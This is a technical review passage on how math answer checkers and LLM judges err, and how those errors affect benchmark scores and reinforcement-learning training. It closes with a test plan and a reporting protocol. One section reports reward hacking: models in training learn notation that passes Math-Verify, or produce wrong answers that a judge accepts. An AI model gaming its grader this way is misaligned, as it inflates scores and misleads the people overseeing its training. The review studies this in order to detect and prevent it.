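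The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on 29,339 examples of successful tool use. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, a bonus of 0.5 if the judge had also used a tool, and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict without one. Accuracy on the cases where the judge used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0% during reinforcement learning. Part of that rise may come from easier cases, because the bonus rewards tool calls even when they are unnecessary. After training, the judge may use tools on pairs that it would have got right anyway.

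| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-Bench | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |

This VerifyBench is a different test from the one by Li and colleagues. On the two harder tests, the small judge with tools scores 2 to 3 points higher than a much larger model without them, and uses fewer than half the tokens. When the judge supplied the reward for training another 4-billion-parameter model, the trained model scored 1.7 to 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.8 to 6.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than with the alternatives, which included Math-Verify.

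Running code removes arithmetic slips, but the judge can still mistranslate a formula when it writes the program, and it must also interpret the output.

### Testing checkers with answers that are equal by construction

Most of these measurements depend on labels from another model. Xin avoided that by starting from 4,990 reference answers and rewriting each in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`. If a checker rejects a rewritten answer, that is a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case. Changes that alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number, reveal false positives in the same way. With 43 kinds of rewriting and four checkers, the audit collected 307,420 verdicts.

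The headline result is that the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Xin describes this as a spread on identical inputs, but the figures leave out the kinds of answer that a checker doesn't claim to handle. The string rules, for example, aren't charged for rejecting every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The audit reports those cases separately, so they can be added back:

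| Checker | Accepted, cases it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 cases |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Text match, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string rules and the three-step checker did equally well on the same cases. They also accepted almost the same answers, and the three-step checker accepted only about 110 that the string rules didn't. Its numerical and symbolic steps therefore added very little to plain text rules, probably because SymPy couldn't parse most of the answers that reached it.

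The two kinds of failure need different repairs. The three-step checker needs a better parser, since all its failures were missing verdicts. Math-Verify always returned a verdict but was sometimes wrong. Its two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the cases, so papers that report using Math-Verify without naming the setting omit a detail that can change the verdict.

#### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures with LaTeX extraction and 74.1% with plain extraction. With either setting, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

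The 93.0% partly reflects the make-up of the test, because about half of the cases were changes of this kind. Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction rejected 37.2% of the whitespace cases, 37.5% of the rewritten sets, and about 1.3% of everything else. The sets accounted for fewer of the rejections because the test had far fewer of them.

Xin also doesn't say how the test wrapped the answers, and Math-Verify's LaTeX extractor needs markers such as dollar signs. Models usually write the full stop after the closing dollar sign, so if the test put it inside, or left the markers out, the failure rate on real responses would differ from the test's. Either way, deleting spaces, line breaks and full stops from the ends of both answers is an easy precaution.

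#### One off, from 10,000 upward

The three-step checker accepted no off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 (1,081 cases) and all of them from 10,000 upward (206 cases). This follows from its relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If the reference is N and the answer is N + 1, the relative difference is 1/N, and

1/N ≤ 10⁻⁴ exactly when N ≥ 10,000.

An answer that is off by k passes once N reaches 10,000k, so when N is one million, the checker accepts an error of 100. The average over all 1,287 cases, 16.0%, hides this dependence on N. This problem is serious for counting problems, where a wrong answer is often off by one and the numbers can be large. The remedy is to compare whole numbers exactly and use the tolerance only when at least one answer is a rounded decimal.

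The audit is also limited because it has one author and 2,000 of its 4,990 starting answers are synthetic. On the other 2,990, the checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin concludes that the checkers' ranking is unchanged, but the top two swap places. The rewritten answers also occur at different rates in the audit than in real responses, so the audit can show where a checker fails but not how many points a benchmark score would lose.

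### How checker errors reach training

Most of the training experiments in this section use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each problem and compares every reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight responses, P and Q, are right.

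| Checker | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts P and Q | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rejects Q by mistake | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, training pushes the model away from Q just as it does from the wrong answers. In the last row, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Xu and colleagues found that this happens often early in training. The Prime Verifier found no right answer in the group for 50% of the problems, while their LLM labels showed none for 35%, so about 15% of the problems were wasted. These are mostly hard problems, where a rare right answer is most useful.

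#### One number for both kinds of error

The measure that links checker errors to training is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A right answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer receives an average reward equal to the false positive rate. J is the first average minus the second. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a checker that accepts everything or decides by coin flip. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

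*Checking the Checkers* quotes error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500. The third row below combines the two checkers, assuming their errors are independent.

| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| LLM judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |
| Rules, then judge on rejections | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.647 |

Adding this judge makes the checker worse. The judge accepts 83.8% of the 10.4% of right answers that the rules reject, which raises the true positive rate by 8.7 points, but it also accepts 33.6% of the wrong answers. In general, adding a judge raises J only if its false positive rate is lower than the share of all right answers that the rules reject and the judge accepts. When the rules already accept 90% of the right answers, the judge's false positive rate must be below 10% even if it accepts all of the other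 right answers.

The same quantity affects benchmarks. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured score is

score = false positive rate + J × a

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The rules score them at 44.8% and 53.8%, while the judge scores them at 58.7% and 63.7%. The judge halves the gap between the models from 10 points to 5, which is a bigger problem than the inflated scores if the purpose is to compare them. You can estimate a model's true accuracy as a = (score − false positive rate)/J, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, but only with error rates measured on that model's own answers.

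#### Does noise only slow learning?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO in a simplified model. Let p be the share of wrong answers that a model gives to a problem, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers disappear if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. If J is 0, nothing changes. In experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below 0, as the equation predicts.

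In this model, errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. With no false negatives, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, so quadrupling t divides p by 16. With any false negatives, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so quadrupling t divides p by only 4.

Experiments partly support this. In *Checking the Checkers*, a Qwen model trained with the reward flipped on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is 0, and the model learned nothing. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

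Training budgets are finite, too. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction by adding errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models on GSM8K. The gap in accuracy persisted even when the researchers used many more responses per problem. The kind of error also matters. In the programming experiments, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

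#### Errors with a pattern

The equation assumes that a checker's errors are random, but real errors aren't. A rule-based checker rejects the same notation every time, so a model can learn to avoid that notation. The review mentions models that learned to add `\boxed{}` to satisfy Math-Verify. This is fairly harmless, but part of the measured improvement then comes from formatting. A model in training can also learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers that a judge accepts.

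*Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, mainly concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can't trigger on purpose, such as wrong reference answers, lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage. The worst results, including complete collapse, come from false positives that a model can learn to produce.

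According to the review, better checkers often bring small gains because even a perfect checker can't speed up learning much if the rules already have a J of about 0.9. For example, xVerify was much more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test but added only 0.8 points over it as a reward. Bad checkers can do harm, though. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

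If the error rates are known, the training method can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small labelled set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then adjusts the rewards. It requires J to be above 0. Because it uses one pair of rates for all questions, it can't correct for errors that depend on the notation.

### A test plan for your own checker

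These tests run from cheapest to most expensive, and the early ones often find enough to fix before anyone has to label data.

1. **Compare every reference answer with itself.** Any rejection or missing verdict is a bug. Xin cites a Hugging Face guide in which a standard grader passed only about 94% of its own reference answers.
2. **Run pairs A to E with their domains declared.** Try D twice, once for x ≥ 0 and once for all real x. If the checker gives the same verdict both times, it is ignoring the domain.
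3. **Rewrite the reference answers.** Add a full stop, a line break, a box and a unit, reorder the terms, and expand the brackets. Wrap the results exactly as your models do.
4. **Make near-misses.** Change a sign, add 1 to a whole number, reverse an inequality and drop one element of a set. Include whole numbers above 10,000, and report results by size instead of only the average.
5. **Submit empty answers,** such as a blank, a colon and a sentence with no mathematics in it.
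6. **Label real responses by hand,** some that the checker accepted and some that it rejected, for every model you plan to compare.

For the last step, the two groups have to be weighted by size. Suppose a checker accepts 700 of 1,000 responses and rejects 300. You label 100 from each group and find 2 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 15 right answers among the rejected ones. Scaling up gives:

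| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 686 | 14 |
| Rejected | 45 | 255 |

The false negative rate is 45/731, or 6.2%, and the false positive rate is 14/269, or 5.2%. J is therefore 0.89, precision is 98%, and recall is 94%.

However, the estimate of the false positive rate is very uncertain. With 2 errors in 100 accepted answers, the true error rate among accepted answers could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%, which puts the false positive rate between about 1.5% and 16%. When most answers on a benchmark are right, wrongly accepted answers are a small fraction of all accepted answers, so it takes more labels to measure them. It's better to label 400 accepted answers and 100 rejected ones than 250 of each if false positives are the main concern, as they are when the checker supplies a training reward.

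The labelling should be repeated when the models change, because Math-Verify's recall was lower for stronger models. A model's answers also change from week to week during training, so the labelled samples should come from both the start and the end of a run. People should do at least part of the labelling, because an LLM used as the reference may make the same mistakes as the judge being tested.

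### What to report with a score

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies, and most of it applies to benchmarks as well. A reader needs:

- the checker's name and version, its extraction setting, its tolerances, and the judge's model and prompt if there is one
- the share of responses on which the checker gave no verdict, and how the score treats them
- the share of accepted answers that each stage accepted, as in the SageMath study, so that readers can see how much depends on the judge
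- the false positive and false negative rates on the evaluated models' own answers, separately, with the number of labels behind each
- for a training run, the reward from the checker beside the reward from a more trusted grader on the same responses, since a widening gap between them means that the model is learning the checker's errors
- the individual verdicts, so that others can re-grade the answers with a different checker.
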